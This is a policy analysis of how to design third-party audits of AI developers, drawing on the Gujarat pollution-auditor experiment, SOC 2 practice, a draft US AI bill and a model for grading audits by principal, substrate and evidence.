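These figures come from a two-year field experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Gujarat has required yearly audits of its most polluting plants since 1996. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and reported to the plant and the state regulator.

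The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But the regulator thought the reports were worthless and hardly reviewed them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit on average, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

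In 2009, the researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement for 233 of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, which they picked at random. The change had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced **back-checks**, in which they repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
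- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The table compares the two groups near the end of the second year, for all pollutants together.

| | Plant chooses and pays | New arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
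| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | about 56% | about 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | about 29 points | about 5 points |

False reports fell by about 80%. Some firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported far more violations under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest auditors. Some cheating continued. Under the new arrangement, 39% of the auditors' dust readings were in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

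About six months after the last audits, plants in the new arrangement also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

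Penalties probably explain why mainly the dirtiest plants responded. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases for readings more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit was unlikely to face either penalty after an honest report. AI audits could have the same weakness, since the White House accord has no enforcement mechanism.

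### Which parts could work for AI

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Auditors reported markedly higher pollution as soon as accuracy pay began, but that compares different years, not randomly chosen groups. The parts also depend on each other. Auditors can take the higher fee and do no extra work if there are no back-checks, and lenient auditors still get more clients if assignment isn't random. An AI scheme that copied only central payment could not be expected to achieve anything like an 80% reduction.

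**Random assignment and central payment** could carry over to AI audits fairly directly. A scheme could collect a levy from developers, keep a list of qualified assessors, and pick one at random for each audit. Under the EU AI Act, the AI Office already takes the choice of assessor away from some large providers, although they still pay the assessor directly. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn the client's business, as one surely would with a frontier developer.

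**Back-checks** work well for anything that stays the same long enough to measure twice, such as connection logs, a refund limit or test runs on a stored version of a model. Even a modest rate of back-checks strongly deters faking. If each reading has a 20% chance of a back-check, an auditor who fakes ten readings has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of avoiding every one. Back-checks work less well for safety arguments, because a second reviewer's disagreement doesn't show that the first reviewer was dishonest.

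**Paying assessors for accuracy** is the hardest part to copy. The Gujarat scheme ranked auditors by accuracy, so a quarter of them would have lost money even if all had been honest. In AI tests with few runs, chance alone could determine which assessors fall in that quarter. It would be fairer to cut an assessor's pay only for differences too large to be due to chance.

### What each check on assessors can detect

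Most schemes let the auditee choose and pay, and supervise the assessor instead.

| Check | Can detect | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation: an outside body reviews the assessor's procedures, staff and independence | Unqualified staff, missing procedures, declared conflicts of interest | Procedures that staff ignore |
| Witnessed audit: the accreditation body watches an assessor at work | Poor questions, badly chosen samples | Shortcuts that assessors take only when nobody is watching |
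| Comparison between laboratories: several test the same item | Faulty tools and methods | Careless or dishonest work for paying clients |
| File inspection: a supervisor reads the records of finished audits | Skipped steps, thin evidence, text copied between clients | Convincing records of work that nobody did |
| Back-check: someone else repeats part of the audit | False results | Errors that both assessors make |

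Comparisons between laboratories have a standard score:

E = (x − X) / √(U² + V²),

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the reference result, and *U* and *V* are their expanded uncertainties. A score beyond −1 or 1 calls for an investigation. Suppose a reference laboratory finds that a model fails on 2.7% of harmful requests, give or take 1.0 point, and another laboratory finds 1.2%, give or take 0.7. The score is about −1.2, so the second laboratory's grader may be missing failures. But the laboratory knows that it is taking part in a comparison and may assign its best people.

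Supervisors can learn more from files by comparing many of them. In Gujarat, 73% of the dust readings that plants' own auditors reported were between 75% and 100% of the limit. This pattern was visible from the reports alone, but it didn't prove false reporting, because plants might have been aiming just below the limit to save money. The back-checks ruled out that explanation, since only 19% of their readings were in the same band.

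**Withdrawal of status** detects nothing by itself, but it gives the other checks some force. An auditor who cares only about money will cheat if

gain from a false report > chance of getting caught × value of the status.

Gujarat could withdraw an auditor's certificate, but there was so little review that a dishonest auditor had almost no chance of being caught. The certificate was also worth little to an honest auditor, because honest audits would have lost money at the usual price.

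### SOC 2 and the sale of speed

A similar problem can arise with SOC 2, even though only licensed accountants can issue the report. The criteria are broad because they have to fit a payroll service as well as a hospital's software supplier. One criterion requires access controls that protect information "to meet the entity's objectives", and the company sets those objectives. The company also designs its own controls and decides whether the report covers anything beyond security, such as privacy or availability. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a type 2 report also covers how well they worked over a period.

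Customers often ask only whether a supplier "has a SOC 2", so a supplier with a sale waiting wants the quickest and cheapest report that customers will accept. Software vendors sell template policies, automatic evidence collection and sometimes an introduction to an audit firm. These services are not improper in themselves, but it is risky for the same template to supply the accountant's tests and conclusions. An accountant who gets clients through the vendor has to please both the vendor and the company being audited.

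As in Gujarat, a low fee can be a warning sign. If the fee pays for 20 hours of work and the report covers 80 controls, the accountant has 15 minutes to test each one and write it up. Other warning signs can be a system description that would fit any company, or tests that consist mostly of reading policies.

Accountancy firms that do this work normally undergo a peer review every three years, in which another firm inspects a selection of their files. The review can expose inadequate work, but the firm under review usually chooses and pays its reviewer, so the reviewer has the same conflict of interest as the firm. The new product that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 will have to compete in this market, and AIUC's several roles add further conflicts.

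### Licensed verifiers in the Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, US lawmakers released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, would license AI auditors, called "independent verification organizations" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Each large frontier developer would have to retain one of these organizations within a year and undergo an audit every six months. A large developer is one with more than $500 million in revenue (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*).

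The draft corrects several weaknesses of the accord. Verifiers would check both whether a developer's safety framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. They would get access to unredacted material, disclose any important limits on that access, and report directly to CAISI. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, they would have to report this within seven days. CAISI would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier lost its independence, its methods became obsolete, or models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe.

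But the developer would still choose its verifier. CAISI could order extra audits to "reproduce or validate" findings. These would resemble back-checks, but they would not be random, and the draft doesn't require a different verifier to do them. Each licence applicant would also propose its own benchmarks and methods. CAISI would set minimum requirements, but two licensed verifiers could still judge the same developer quite differently.

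Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had audited. The only exception would be wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity is reasonable in that few firms would accept a job in which one mistake could bankrupt them, but it also removes a reason to be careful. The regime would therefore have to rely more on the threat of losing the licence. That threat looks weak too, because the regime would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it, and a developer would undergo only four or five regular audits in that time.

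The draft has not become law. On 23 July, Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes as drawn from the draft. The bill includes independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that by 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse.

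### A standards board and an auditor of auditors

An AI audit standards board would write a single set of audit rules for all assessors, including the minimum evidence for each kind of conclusion, and revise them as models change. An "auditor of auditors" would inspect finished audits and penalize assessors for bad ones. It would need the board's rules to judge audits by more than opinion, and without its inspections, assessors may ignore those rules, as happened in Gujarat.

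The PCAOB does both jobs for audits of US listed companies, and it also decides which firms may audit and imposes fines. It did not change who hires the auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but the 2002 reform left this out. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly.

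### Grading an audit by its weakest link

In Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, every audit of an AI agent would come with three grades from 0 to 3:

- **Principal (P):** who controls the auditor. An outside firm that the auditee pays gets a 2, and one that a third party appoints and pays gets a 3.
- **Substrate (S):** how far the auditor's AI tools differ from the system under audit. Tools from the same model family may have the same blind spots.
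- **Evidence (E):** who could have altered or invented the records without leaving a trace.

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints an auditor who uses the auditee's model to check the auditee's account of events, the audit gets a 0. A developer that won't disclose what its model is built on gets at most a 1 for substrate.

Ghanem and Al-Bander also modelled how many faults different audits would find after the audited agent had missed them. Suppose an internal team uses a second agent from the same model family. They assume that 90% of the first agent's misses come from weaknesses the two agents share. The second agent then catches about 9.9% of the missed faults, and the team reports 60% of those, so the audit reveals

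0.099 × 0.6 ≈ 5.9%.

This audit cannot detect log tampering, because it relies on logs that an operator can rewrite. The last column shows each audit's result on the type of fault it handles worst.

| Audit | P, S, E | Grade | Faults revealed, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, ordinary logs | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Regulator's auditor, different tools, ordinary logs | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 0% |
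| Internal team, different tools, protected records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 52% |
| Outside firm, middling tools and records | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 46% |
| Outside firm, different tools, protected records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77% |

An audit's lowest grade can mislead, since two audits with a lowest grade of 1 reveal 0% and 52%, and the better one does better than an audit with a lowest grade of 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want reports to include all three grades. Averaging the grades would be worse, because it overstates the worst-case result for 92% of the possible combinations.

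The percentages come from assumptions, not measurements. One assumption is that an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90% of the faults it finds, and the Gujarat results cast doubt on it. At plants there that paid their own auditors, back-checks found that about 44% of readings were over the limit, but the auditors reported about 16% as over. So they reported at most 35% of the violations, compared with at most 86% under the new arrangement. Replacing 90% with 35% in the model cuts the 77% in the last row to about 30%.

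The comparison is rough because many Gujarat auditors probably never took the readings, and AI evaluators may be more honest. But the model's conclusion that changing the principal is the lowest priority of the three depends heavily on how honest paid auditors are. ISO/IEC 42006, by contrast, covers only the auditor's impartiality, not shared AI tools or tampering with records.

### Cost, expertise and capture

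The objection about cost is weakest for the largest developers. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate, under strong assumptions, that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits. For a frontier audit that costs $1 million, back-checks that repeat a fifth of the work might add $200,000, which a company with $500 million in revenue can afford. A start-up that needs a certificate to win its first customer may not be able to afford them, so smaller companies probably need fewer back-checks or a subsidy.

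**Scarce expertise** is a more serious problem. METR's study of AI-driven research at Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks. Repeating it at six developers twice a year would take about seven full-time people to answer one question. Ten such questions would take about seventy, and the developers they audit would want to hire them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer and one has a conflict of interest, choosing the auditor by lot achieves little, and the regulator will hesitate to revoke either remaining firm's licence.

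**Capture** means the supervisor comes to serve the industry it supervises. Central payment moves the conflict of interest to whoever controls the fund and the list of assessors. In Gujarat, the researchers assigned the auditors and raised the money, so the experiment doesn't show that a regulator would run the system as honestly. Duflo and colleagues also warn that back-checkers might collude with auditors after a few years. The US draft would let CAISI charge fees to verifiers and large developers, though it also authorises $100 million a year in public money.

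One defence against collusion is for the supervisor to secretly change something and see whether the monitor reports it, an idea from a theoretical paper that Duflo and colleagues cite. A scheme could plant a fault in a test copy of a system without telling the assessor or the back-checker, and investigate both if neither finds it.
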